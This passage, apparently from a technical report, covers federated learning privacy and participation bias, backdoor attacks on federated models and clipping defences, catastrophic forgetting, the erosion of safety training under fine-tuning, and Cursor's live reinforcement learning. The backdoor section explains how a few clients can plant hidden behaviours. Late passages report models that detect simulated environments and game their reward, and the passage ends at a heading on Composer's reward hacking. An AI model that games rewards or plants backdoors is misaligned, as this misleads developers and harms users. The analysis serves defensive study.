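Crash recovery can also weaken privacy in such a system. Suppose a program releases a model every ten rounds and fails during round 206. It can safely restart from the saved state of any round from 200 to 205, but no earlier. Restarting from round 195 would make it release the model for round 200 a second time with fresh noise, and anyone who averaged the two versions would remove some of the noise.

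The new system does not fit the earlier definition of federated learning. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) defined it as training in which raw data stay with the client, and clients send only updates meant to be combined immediately. Gboard's phones now upload the examples themselves, though in encrypted form. In 2024, Google's researchers had proposed a new definition, under which clients must keep control over their data, which programs may use them and how well the results hide individuals, wherever the data are stored.

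There is a good case for the change. Keeping data on the phone was a means to privacy, and users could not verify the old system's most important protection, the noise. Outside experts can now read the program that adds it. *Federated Learning in Practice* also acknowledges that calling a system "federated learning" has never been enough to describe its privacy.

However, the new arrangement shifts trust to AMD and Intel, which make the processors. Someone who finds a flaw in the hardware, or infers the data inside it from signals such as timing, could expose what people typed, whereas the old system's servers held only changes to weights. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current protected hardware has known weaknesses. The keys expire, for example after 30 days, which limits how long any program can read an upload, but the key service enforces this only on a best-effort basis.

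### Whose typing counts

The two systems drew on very different numbers of people. For a Japanese model, the old system ran 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 phones in each round. Google's servers detected 35.5 million phones that were available at some point, meaning on wi-fi, plugged in and sufficiently charged.

| Available phones in the old system | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Contributed to the model | 8.5 million | 24% |
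| Never received any work from the server | 20.5 million | 58% |
| Received work but never finished it | 6.5 million | 18% |

The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. Most of the available phones that sent nothing had no suitable data. Few failed because they were interrupted, since preparing an upload takes much less time than training.

Despite its size, the old system's sample of 8.5 million people was probably not representative, because the server was more likely to pick phones that were often available, or that were available when few others were. In the American population that Bonawitz and colleagues studied, participation varied fourfold between the busiest and quietest hours. The 3,000 rounds had 19.5 million places in total, so each contributing phone took part 2.3 times on average. The new system spreads the places evenly and has 17.8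 million uploads for a similar number of places, so few phones need to be counted twice.

*Characterizing Impacts of Heterogeneity in Federated Learning upon Large-Scale Smartphone Data* (2020) examined which phones get left out of training. Phones in frequent use are less likely to check in for training, and cheap phones are less likely to finish it. The first effect was larger. A phone that is seldom idle may well belong to someone who types a lot, so a keyboard model may get less training data from its heaviest users, causing a distribution shift between training and use.

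The new system leaves some of this bias in place. A phone must still be charging and on wi-fi to upload, and the 35.5 million "available" phones exclude any that never met both conditions. Bonawitz and colleagues pointed out that in some countries most people rarely have an unmetered connection. Faster collection may also add a new bias, because six days of typing could fall in a holiday or election week. Collecting for longer would even this out, but the keys would then expire sooner after training began.

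Privacy methods can affect who takes part. *Local Differential Privacy for Federated Learning with Fixed Memory Usage* (Behnia, Birrell and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a common way of choosing random batches makes memory use vary between 7 and 21 gigabytes. A small hospital whose computers cannot handle the peaks might drop out, and the shared model could then work less well for its patients. The paper's method keeps the batch size fixed.

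*Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021) describes Apple's system, which uses only devices whose owners have opted in, and only while they meet the same conditions as Google's phones. The paper acknowledges that both rules may also bias Apple's results. Apple first built the system to tune personalised speech recognition. The server sent out possible settings, and devices tried them on stored recordings and returned only the accuracy scores. When Apple later added federated learning, devices added noise to their model changes before sending them. Apple's product teams commonly run A/B tests before a full release, which might reveal whether participation bias has made a model worse.

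### What the new system gained

Each time a phone takes part in training, the model can reveal a little more about its owner, so the noise needed to protect privacy depends on how often phones return and how soon. For one English model, the old system let a phone contribute again after six days. By round 5,000, a phone could have taken part eight times, with as few as 561 rounds between turns. The new system had all 11.8 million uploads before training began, so it could plan ahead. Each phone took part at most three times, with at least 1,822 rounds between turns. For the same privacy budget, this reduced the noise setting from 9.54 to 5.16.

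Google then ran a public A/B test of models of this kind, with 3.5 million devices in each group. The best new English model had a privacy budget of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model in general use, and took three weeks to train instead of two months. Typing speed and the share of words that users went back to change were about the same.

These budgets are values of ρ, a measure of privacy loss that is easier to add up over many rounds than ε. A standard formula converts one to the other:

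ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ)).

With δ = 10⁻¹⁰, a ρ of 0.641 gives an ε of about 8.3, and a ρ of 0.215 gives about 4.7. Cutting ρ to about a third therefore lowers ε by less than half, but it lowers the permitted change in probabilities from a factor of about 4,000 to about 100.

The models are still small. Daly and colleagues have used the new system for models of up to 10 million weights, while the old one had a practical limit of 10 to 20 million. Moving the computation off the phone removes the main obstacle to larger models, but training them efficiently may require graphics processors inside the protected hardware and faster links between machines. Until then, this evidence applies to keyboard models far smaller than even the 500-million-weight model that Geng and colleagues trained on phones.

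### Accuracy for smaller groups

If a group making up 1% of users typed 5% more slowly with the new model, the average typing speed would drop by only 0.05%. Differential privacy makes such losses more likely because, as in the earlier example, a habit shared by 65 phones is much harder to distinguish from the noise than one shared by 3,250. Clipping adds to the problem because someone whose language differs from what the model predicts tends to produce a larger change, which clipping shrinks more.

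*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) reports this pattern in several kinds of model. After private training, a gender classifier was much less accurate on black faces than on white ones, and the gap was wider than without privacy. The paper reports similar effects in other image tasks and in sentiment analysis of text.

Later work confirmed that the effect can be large but found it is not universal. In one experiment in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020), private training lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points on well-represented classes and by 68 points on an under-represented one. On Adult and Dutch, two datasets of personal records, the minority group did not always lose more accuracy. Group size is evidently only one factor, and the result also depends on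 the model, the privacy method and how complex the group's data are.

Privacy protection can also be uneven. *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) calculated a separate ε for each person or image. Groups on which the model was less accurate generally had a higher ε, meaning weaker protection. In one image dataset, the average ε was 44% higher for cats, the class with the lowest accuracy, than for cars, the class with the highest. In a face dataset, it was 35% higher for the ethnic group with the lowest accuracy than for the group with the highest. Unusual examples are harder to learn, so they keep producing large changes to the model throughout training, which raises their ε.

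*SoK* (2023), a survey of fairness and privacy, reports that accuracy gaps between groups depend on the privacy method. In PATE, several models trained on separate parts of the data vote on labels for a new model, with noise added to the votes. PATE showed smaller gaps than the usual clipping and noise at similar levels of privacy. Other researchers have proposed corrections that reduced the gaps in experiments, but none guarantees equal accuracy.

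These studies trained models in one place and clipped the effect of single examples, whereas Gboard's method limits each phone's whole contribution. The same mechanism should operate in both, but the effect in Gboard could be much larger or smaller. Google could measure it by comparing dialects or regions within each A/B group. With 3.5 million devices, a group making up 1% of users would still include 35,000 people.

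### How a few clients can plant a behaviour

Anyone with a suitable phone can be a client, including someone who wants to corrupt the model. The developer would probably notice an attack that made the model worse for everybody. A subtler attack plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen.

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) showed that federated averaging makes it easy to plant a backdoor in a shared model. Suppose 100 clients take part in a round late in training, when honest clients barely change the model. If an attacker tries to raise one weight by 0.3 by sending a change of 0.3, the weight rises by only 0.003, because the server divides the change by 100. If the attacker sends 30 instead, the weight rises by 0.3. In the paper's experiments, a single attacker in a single round could make an image model perform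 the backdoor task perfectly while still doing its main task well. In a simulated word predictor with 80,000 clients, 8 attackers were enough for the backdoor to work half the time. Attackers who could falsify only their training data, and not the changes they sent, needed 400 clients for the same result.

Ordinary tests are unlikely to find a behaviour that only rare queries trigger, because those queries barely change how often it appears overall. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) built attacks from inputs that are easy to classify but rare in training and test data. One of their models labelled aircraft in the colours of Southwest Airlines as trucks, and another completed sentences about Athens with negative words. They also proved that detecting backdoors is computationally intractable in general. These failures would affect the people who send the rare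 inputs, who are often members of small groups.

With secure aggregation, the server can read only the total of the clients' changes, so it cannot look for individual changes that are unusually large or point in an odd direction. If it later discovers a backdoor, it cannot tell which client planted it. *SAFELearning* (2021) notes that existing detectors need readable individual changes, and proposes a form of secure aggregation that would make detection possible again. *BaFFLe* (2020) instead checks the combined model after each round, but this is less likely to catch a behaviour that appears only on inputs the checkers do not think to try.

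Clipping is an obvious defence, and it works without anyone reading the changes. With a limit of 1, the attacker in the example can move the average by only 0.01 per round. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) tested this on handwritten digits from 3,383 people. Clipping largely stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary digits, and adding a little noise helped further. Even without a defence, the attack was weaker when fewer than 1% of clients were malicious.

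The defence works less well on text. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2020) reports that clipping reduced a backdoor's success from 90% to 26% on a set of small photographs. On comments from Reddit, three backdoors still worked 60% to 70% of the time. Wang and colleagues' attacks on rare inputs also survived clipping and small amounts of noise. Their attackers kept each change small enough to get past the defences, and honest clients had few examples that would correct the behaviour. Methods that reject unusual changes also rejected changes from honest users whose data were different.

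### Whether such attacks are practical

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that researchers have exaggerated the danger. Many experiments let the attacker control a quarter of all clients, which for Gboard, with about a billion installations, would mean 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1% of clients a realistic upper limit for attackers who falsify data, and 0.01% for those who break into phones and alter the changes sent to the server. The table shows their accuracy results when the server's only defence is averaging.

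| Task | No attack | False data from 0.1% of clients | False changes from 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Small photographs | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

A loss of 9 or 10 points of accuracy from 0.01% of clients is not trivial. But with simple defences such as clipping, even 1% of clients usually lowered accuracy by less than a point. Among organisations such as banks and hospitals, which know one another and sign contracts, falsified data had no effect. The point about the number of phones is sound, even though two of the paper's four authors worked at Google, which has an interest in this conclusion.

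The study covers only attacks that aim to reduce overall accuracy, so it does not settle the question of backdoors. Wang and colleagues needed 0.5% to 1% of clients, at least five times the higher of the two limits. But Bagdasaryan and colleagues used 8 attackers among 80,000 clients, or 0.01%, which is within the range that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. A clipping limit would make that attack harder.

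Percentages can also mislead when a product has many separate models. Google trains Gboard's models by language and location. An attacker who needed 0.01% of phones would need 100,000 out of a billion, but only 3,550 of the 35.5 million available for the Japanese model. At Shejwalkar and colleagues' price of $25 for a cheap phone, 3,550 phones would cost about $89,000, compared with $2.5 million for 100,000. Attacking the model for a language with few speakers would take even fewer phones. The attacker would still have to get past Google's checks that each phone is genuine and unmodified, which is probably harder than buying the phones.

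More recent experiments complicate the picture, but their conditions are not much closer to those of real products. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reran many published attacks and defences under the same conditions. Some attacks did much worse than first reported, in one case because the original test had all the attackers take part at once, which random selection seldom allows. Another became much weaker after Dao and colleagues fixed a programming error. But the strongest attack on small photographs succeeded every time against six of seven methods for combining changes safely. The benchmark assumed that 10% of clients were malicious, a hundred times Shejwalkar and colleagues' higher limit. It also let the server read every change, which helps the defenders. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found in small simulations that the noise added for privacy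 can also hide malicious changes from software designed to detect them.

In Gboard's new system, phones upload examples, and the approved program computes and clips the changes itself, so an attacker can no longer send an arbitrary change to the weights. The attacker can only falsify the examples, which took 50 times as many clients as sending arbitrary changes in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word predictor. Google's engineers cannot read the uploads to look for suspicious text, but they could add an automatic filter to the program. The filter would have to avoid discarding text from people who write unusually, or it would bring back the bias that the new system reduced.

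A backdoor in a released keyboard would last for a time that depends on how the developer updates the model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assumed that federated models keep training throughout their deployment, which gives attackers repeated chances but also lets honest users' data gradually remove the backdoor. In one of Dao and colleagues' tests, this took 263 rounds of honest training. Gboard's released models do not change between versions, so an attacker cannot alter one after release, but a backdoor already in it would stay until Google replaced the model.

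## Learning continuously from new data, and what is forgotten

Gboard's models stay the same between releases, even if their users' writing changes. With online updates, a model's weights change as new data arrive, which suits settings where data quickly become outdated. In chip factories, for example, models estimate product quality from sensor readings. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026) explains that a model trained only on past data can gradually stop matching current operating conditions there.

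### Online gradient descent

The basic algorithm applies an ordinary training step once to each new example:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η∇ℓ(t),

where w(t) stands for the weights when example t arrives, ℓ(t) for the loss on that example and η for the learning rate, or step size.

*From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a heating and cooling system for buildings that learns this way. A small model, with about 14,000 weights for each group of equipment, forecasts the temperatures at the next cycle. When the real readings arrive, the system computes the squared error, takes one training step and makes the next forecast. It has no separate test set, but the errors are a fair measure of accuracy because the model makes each forecast before the real readings arrive. However, each error comes from a slightly different version of the model.

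A faulty reading would also become a training example, so the system applies five safeguards before a reading can change the weights. These include filling in a missing reading with the last forecast, checking that values fall within a set range and limiting the size of the gradient. A sensor that always reads two degrees too warm would probably pass, since its readings are plausible.

Theorists judge online learning by its regret, which is the model's total loss so far minus the total loss of the best single set of weights, chosen with hindsight: R(T) = Σ ℓ(t) at w(t) − min over w of Σ ℓ(t) at w, with both sums over the first T examples. If the losses are bowl-shaped and the gradients have limited size, a step size proportional to 1/√T keeps regret from growing faster than √T. With four times as many examples, the limit on total regret doubles, so the limit on average regret per example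 halves. Neural networks don't have bowl-shaped losses, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to them. A model with low regret can also perform poorly, because there may be no fixed set of weights that does well in a changing world. And regret counts only the examples that arrive, so if a heating model forgets winter during the summer, the forgetting doesn't add to its regret until the cold returns.

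The step size determines how fast a model adapts, and a running average is the simplest illustration. If the loss is ½(w − x)², where x is the newest observation, the update becomes

w ← (1 − η)w + ηx.

After n observations, the old estimate has a weight of (1 − η)ⁿ in the new one. At η = 0.01, this weight falls to half after about 69 observations, since 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5.

Suppose a courier firm tracks its average delivery time this way. Individual deliveries take 30 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. Roadworks then raise the average to 40 minutes.

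| Step size η | Deliveries until the estimate reaches about 35 minutes | Typical error from noise once the estimate settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 2.3 minutes |
| 0.01 | 69 | 0.7 minutes |
| 0.001 | 693 | 0.2 minutes |

With the largest step, the estimate responds to the roadworks within a morning, but it also jumps after a few unlucky deliveries. When the roadworks end, the firm has to relearn the old average whatever the step size, because it has stored only one number.

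### Catastrophic forgetting and its remedies

Training a neural network on a new skill can destroy an old one, even when it has room for both. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and usually measure it as the fall in performance on an earlier task after training on later ones. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) describes a language model with 2 billion weights that was trained in stages to turn plain-language requests into settings for a computing platform. After later stages, its answers to earlier kinds of request left out required clauses and included settings that did not exist.

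A model with two weights, u and v, shows how this happens. The old task has the loss ½(u − 1)², and the new task has the loss ½(u + v − 3)². Training on the old task from zero gives u = 1 and v = 0. Training on the new task raises both weights equally, because both affect its loss equally, until u = 2 and v = 1. The new task's loss is now zero, but the old task's loss has risen from 0 to 0.5. The values u = 1 and v = 2 would have given zero loss on both tasks. Gradient descent reached a different solution because the new task's loss depends only on u + v, so nothing in the new training kept u at 1.

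The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes some old data into the new training data. In the example, both losses are zero only at u = 1 and v = 2. Even a small share of old data eventually brings the model to that point, though a smaller share takes longer.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) needs no old data during later training. It adds a penalty for moving weights that the old task depends on:

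new loss + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²,

where wᵢ* is the old value of weight i, Fᵢ is an estimate of its importance to the old task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, F is 1 for u and 0 for v, so only v has moved by the end of training.

A developer can also leave the original weights unchanged and train only added parameters, such as a LoRA adapter. Removing the adapter restores the old model exactly. But while the adapter is in use, the product runs on the original weights plus the adapter's changes, and this combination can forget as much as a fully retrained model.

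Distillation uses a copy of the earlier model as a teacher. The developer chooses some inputs and penalises the new model when its outputs on them differ from the copy's. This doesn't require correct answers for the old task, but it protects only the behaviour that those inputs bring out.

*MSSR* (2026) considers replay the most practical of these methods for large language models. EWC needs reliable importance estimates for billions of weights, distillation adds computation and storage, and separate components complicate deployment. The methods can also be combined, and *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) does this with replay, distillation and importance penalties. None of these methods removes a real conflict between tasks, such as the one in the federated example, where the best weights for clients A and B were 0 and 1.

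### How well the remedies work on language models

In the computing-platform study, replay kept the measure of forgetting at or below 0.07. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) tested a much smaller amount of replay on adapters trained to solve reasoning problems. Some adapters were trained repeatedly on the same solution to each problem, while others were trained on a different correct solution each time the problem came up, using eight solutions per problem.

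During later training, the drilled adapter lost an extra 13.1 percentage points. Replaying the model's own earlier training texts as 6.25% of each batch cut the extra loss to 1.1 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Using fresh solutions in the first place also prevented the extra loss. Replay was tested only in the gentler kind of later training, so a harsher update might need more of it. The weakness appeared only after further training, so a test of the finished adapter would have missed it. Two checkpoints with equal scores at release can therefore differ greatly in how much they lose in the next update.

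Replay was much less effective in *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026), which trained a Qwen2.5 model on Brazil's official clinical guidelines. The table shows the average score on five unrelated benchmarks, which was about 68.8 before this training.

| Method | Less training data | More training data |
|---|---|---|
| Training all weights | 66.9 | 64.1 |
| LoRA | 62.8 | 61.1 |
| Training all weights, with 50% replay | 67.4 | 64.3 |

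Replay saved half a point at most, and it lowered the scores on both medical tests. One possible reason is that the researchers replayed English web text in place of Qwen's original training data, whereas the reasoning study replayed text its model had been trained on.

Models trained with LoRA forgot the most. This contradicts the common view that LoRA learns less than full training but also forgets less. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) repeats that view. A developer who chooses LoRA to protect a model's other abilities should still test those abilities.

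Developers who build on a fully open model have better material for replay. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes further training of Nemotron 3 Super, whose later-stage training data are public. The team replayed some of these data along with new text generated by the unmodified model, so it could choose which abilities to preserve. But *Learning through Discernment* notes that training a model on its own outputs can degrade it over generations. A team that makes many updates would probably do better to generate replay text from the original model each time than from the latest one.

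### Predictive maintenance at Bosch

Factories may be unable to keep the data that replay requires. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied maintenance data from Bosch covering 25 product configurations over five years. New configurations entered production while earlier ones remained in operation, so a prediction model had to learn the new ones without getting worse at the old ones. The machines produced too much sensor data for Bosch to store it all and repeatedly retrain the model on it.

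Methods designed to prevent forgetting made better predictions than the alternatives, which included ordinary fine-tuning, online learning and a separate model for each configuration. They also lowered cost-related indicators by more than 40%. Online learning probably did worse because adapting to the newest configuration made it less accurate on older ones that were still running. Using separate models prevents forgetting between configurations, so their poorer results suggest that the configurations had common patterns that a shared model could learn from all of them.

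In another Bosch study, *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026) reconstructed old training data that had not been kept, using the model's weights, and mixed it with new data. They report large gains on public datasets and on Bosch's records from precision machining. The same technique could be a privacy problem in a model trained on personal data, because some of that data might still be recoverable from the weights after the records are deleted.

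### Test-time training

Some experimental language models change part of their weights while they process a single input. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the slow weights, which ordinary training sets and which then stay fixed, from the fast weights, which belong to one input and change as the model reads it. In a typical design:

1. The model processes a chunk of the input with its current fast weights.
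2. It computes a loss on that chunk, for example from its errors in predicting the next word.
3. It takes a gradient step on the fast weights only.
4. It processes the next chunk with the new fast weights.

The fast weights serve as a memory of the earlier text. Many designs need a specially built model, but *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses matrices that nearly all language models already have, so developers can add the method to an existing model without training a new one from scratch.

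Most of the work published in 2026 was on models far smaller than the leading ones. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) trained models with up to 1.3 billion weights. Its method stayed above 90% accuracy at finding a passkey hidden in texts eight times as long as those used in training, but it only matched earlier methods in ordinary language modelling.

*Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) tested updates on existing open models with 1.7 to 27 billion weights, without first training them to use such updates. Feng and colleagues' method and a similar one do train the model for this first, which takes tens of billions of tokens, or word pieces. The paper also cites proofs that one common form of test-time training is equivalent to linear attention, a mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier parts of its input. This form of training is therefore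 closer to reading the input than to lasting learning.

A developer can freeze and test such a model like any other, since the slow weights and the update rule stay fixed. The tests should include long inputs, because the fast weights change as the model processes text, and it may behave differently after a whole book than after a paragraph. Saving a user's fast weights for the next session would be an online update.

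### Whether safety training survives harmless updates

A model can forget its training to refuse dangerous requests, just as it can forget other skills. In October 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat gave more harmful responses after fine-tuning on harmless data. According to *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025), GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals fell by up to 30% after fine-tuning on a few thousand ordinary examples, and ten deliberately harmful examples eliminated them entirely. Each experiment in the 2023 study involved a single round of fine-tuning, as AI Engineer's *continual learning* points out, so the study did not establish whether the damage accumulates over repeated rounds.

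*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found the same weakening in Llama-2 and Mistral models after training on mathematics problems, sentiment analysis or code. The models complied with harmful requests more often after each kind of training, and even more often when the training data included harmful examples.

In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on five subjects in turn, with 5,000 examples for each. Their safety score is the average of the model's scores for refusing harmful requests, truthfulness and freedom from bias.

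| Method | Before | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| 10% safety examples mixed in | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeGrad, an earlier defence | 91.4 | 84.1 | 76.2 | 67.4 | 60.5 | 54.3 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

The downward trend fits the earlier studies, but there are reasons to doubt the exact figures. Refusals make up a third of the score, so a model that went from refusing every harmful request to refusing none would lose only 33.3 points. Ordinary training lost 47.8 points over the first three subjects, which means truthfulness and bias must have worsened sharply too. Yet the model's score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, barely fell, from 46.1 to 44.8. The paper also gives the same combined score on the subject tests, 62.7, after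 each of the first three subjects, which would be unlikely if these were separate measurements.

Guo and colleagues attribute the fragility to earlier safety training, which mainly affects the first few words of a response. If a model has learned to begin with a refusal, thousands of examples that begin with a helpful answer could weaken the habit, even if none of them is harmful.

SafeAnchor estimates which directions of change in the adapter's weights affect safety, then removes most or all of the movement in those directions from each training step. In the two-weight example, if u were protected this way, only v would change. This filtering provided most of the benefit, raising the score after three subjects from about 44 to about 80. The method also penalises changes in the model's outputs on safety examples, which is a form of distillation.

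After each subject, SafeAnchor tests the model on 200 harmful requests and gives it more safety training if its refusal rate has fallen more than 5% below the original model's. Comparing with the original model matters because many small losses could each pass a comparison with the previous version. The protection lowered the model's scores on the subject tests by 1.3 points after three subjects.

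General remedies for forgetting were less effective. After three subjects, the safety score was 52.1 with EWC and 64.8 with replay, which mixed in safety examples. These examples came from a public collection rather than the model's own safety training, which may again have limited the benefit of replay.

Safety may not always decline gradually. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) draws on earlier work in which safety held steady while the model's weights stayed within a region called the "safety basin", and collapsed abruptly at its edge. If so, passing safety tests after each of three updates would give a developer little assurance that the model would still be safe after a fourth.

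The open models in these experiments date from 2023 and have about 7 billion weights, so the effect could be quite different in size in today's leading models. A developer that repeats its safety training before every release should also avoid much of the accumulated loss. The risk is greater for a company that keeps fine-tuning a downloaded model, or for a product that updates without pausing for safety training.

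### Federated clients whose data change at different times

In federated learning, a change in the world may reach some clients weeks before others. In their master's thesis written with Volvo, *Detection and Adaptation of Staggered Concept Drift in Federated Online Learning*, Forsman and Jakobson (2026) studied this problem, called staggered concept drift, with fleets of lorries in mind. Concept drift is a change in the relationship between a model's inputs and the right output. For example, a lorry uses a different amount of fuel at a given speed once the road is covered in snow.

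Suppose the best value of a model weight is 0 on dry roads and 1 on snow. If three of ten lorries are in snow, and each lorry's model trains fully on its own data, the server's average is 0.3, which is wrong for all ten. Every time the server sends out this average, the models in the three lorries lose some of what they just learned about snow.

In the system Forsman and Jakobson propose, each client trains online and monitors its prediction errors. When a drift detector finds that the errors have risen, the client adapts its model to the new data. As in IFCA, the server keeps a separate model for each group of similar clients, but it regroups the clients as their data change. The server can keep the snow model even when no lorry is using it, so the fleet doesn't have to relearn snow each winter.

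The system depends on the detectors being accurate. If one misses a change, the client stays in the wrong group and its updates corrupt the group's model, as an attacker's updates might. A false alarm could make a client discard useful learning. Forsman and Jakobson tested the system on Raspberry Pi computers with artificial data whose patterns changed suddenly, gradually or repeatedly, and left tests on real vehicle data to future work.

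### Which products update continuously in late 2026

Continuous updating is most practical for small forecasting and control models, such as the one in *From Data to Valves*, because the next sensor reading soon provides the correct value. Developers still generally update large language models in discrete releases, which Feng and colleagues call "train then deploy". GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.6 are examples, according to their developers' system cards. The time between releases varies widely, and the coding tool Cursor has shortened it to hours for models trained on its users' reactions.

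## Training on the reactions of live users

Cursor makes a code editor whose AI models learn from the people using them. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, and its Composer model is an agent that carries out whole requests, such as fixing a bug. A heating forecast can be checked against the next sensor reading, but a request for code has no single correct answer. Cursor instead turns users' reactions into a reward signal, a score that the models are trained to raise through reinforcement learning.

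### Cursor Tab and the policy gradient

Cursor's Tab model runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, so it handles more than 400 million requests a day. The user can accept its suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. In 2022, GitHub's rival product Copilot used a separate small model to score suggestions and hid those below 15%. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how Cursor trained Tab itself to hold back poor suggestions.

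In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when its chance of success is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward will show only those suggestions. Cursor's real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model jumps to another part of the code.

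Cursor adjusts the weights with a policy gradient. In its standard form, the gradient of the average reward J is

∇J(w) = E[R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s; w)],

where s is the situation (here, the state of the user's code), a is the model's action, R is the reward, and π(a | s; w) is the probability that a model with weights w takes that action. The term ∇ log π is the direction in which the weights must move to make the action more likely. E stands for the average over many situations and actions. An accepted suggestion therefore pushes the weights towards making it again, and a rejected one pushes them a third as hard the other way. The model chooses its actions partly at random, so users react to a range of alternatives.

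The formula is valid only if the actions come from the model with its current weights. If a checkpoint suggests a line of code too often and users reject it, one update may make the line rare enough. A second update from the same rejections would make it rarer still, even if users now accept the few suggestions that remain. The old data also contain no reactions to suggestions that only the new checkpoint makes. Cursor therefore releases each Tab checkpoint and collects new reactions before the next update. The cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours, enough time for 25 to 33 million requests if they arrive at an even rate.

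The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit came from showing fewer unwanted ones. For example, if users had accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions before, they would now accept 303 of 790, and rejections would fall from 700 to 487.

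### A new Composer every five hours

In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a similar process for Composer:

1. Cursor serves a checkpoint to its users.
2. The editor records how they respond, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions.
3. Software converts the responses into reward signals.
4. A training step adjusts all the model's weights.
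5. Cursor tests the new checkpoint for significant regressions. The tests include CursorBench, a set of tasks taken from its own engineers' work.
6. If the results are good, the new checkpoint replaces the old one and the cycle starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor could release as many as 144 checkpoints in 30 days. A published test of Composer would cover only one of them. If Cursor compares each checkpoint only with the one before, it could miss a drop of 0.05 points per release, which would add up to about 7 points after 144 releases.

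Cursor also trains Composer in simulated coding sessions, which reproduce a user's computer well but do a poor job of simulating the user's behavior. Cursor's Federico Cassano says in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes detect that an environment is fake, and then tries tricks to earn a better reward. Training on real sessions avoids both problems.

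Live training also has drawbacks. In a simulation, the model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, which gives a precise idea of what works, but a real user's request yields only one attempt. Expensive processors sit idle until users react. Bad attempts also reach real people, who may stop using the product, so the model has to be good before live training begins. Cursor therefore uses live training to refine a model that has already learned to reason and use tools in simulation.

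Cursor ran an A/B test of a version of Composer 1.5 trained this way against the previous version. The users in the test had chosen Auto, a setting that lets Cursor pick the model.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Time taken to respond | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues do not give the underlying rates or the number of users, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge. The first two measures resemble the reactions that the training rewards, so they would probably improve somewhat even if the model had become worse in ways users do not notice. Faster responses could mean that Composer works more efficiently or that it checks its work less.

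Cursor has continued the practice with a later model. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes shipping improved checkpoints several times a day and was still online in August 2026. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor that month, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*.

Not every user contributes training data. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, from November 2026, describes the theft of stored agent sessions that Cursor had permission to use for training, all from people who had not turned on Privacy Mode. Programmers with confidential code are presumably more likely to turn it on, so the model may learn less from their kind of work, much as Gboard's may learn less from the heaviest typists. The theft affected fewer than 0.05% of users who had Privacy Mode off. The attacker used passwords or keys found in some of the sessions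 to get into other Cursor systems. Federated learning aims to avoid the risk of storing user data centrally.

### How Composer exploited its reward

A model can raise its score without doing what the reward's designers wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of it from live training.

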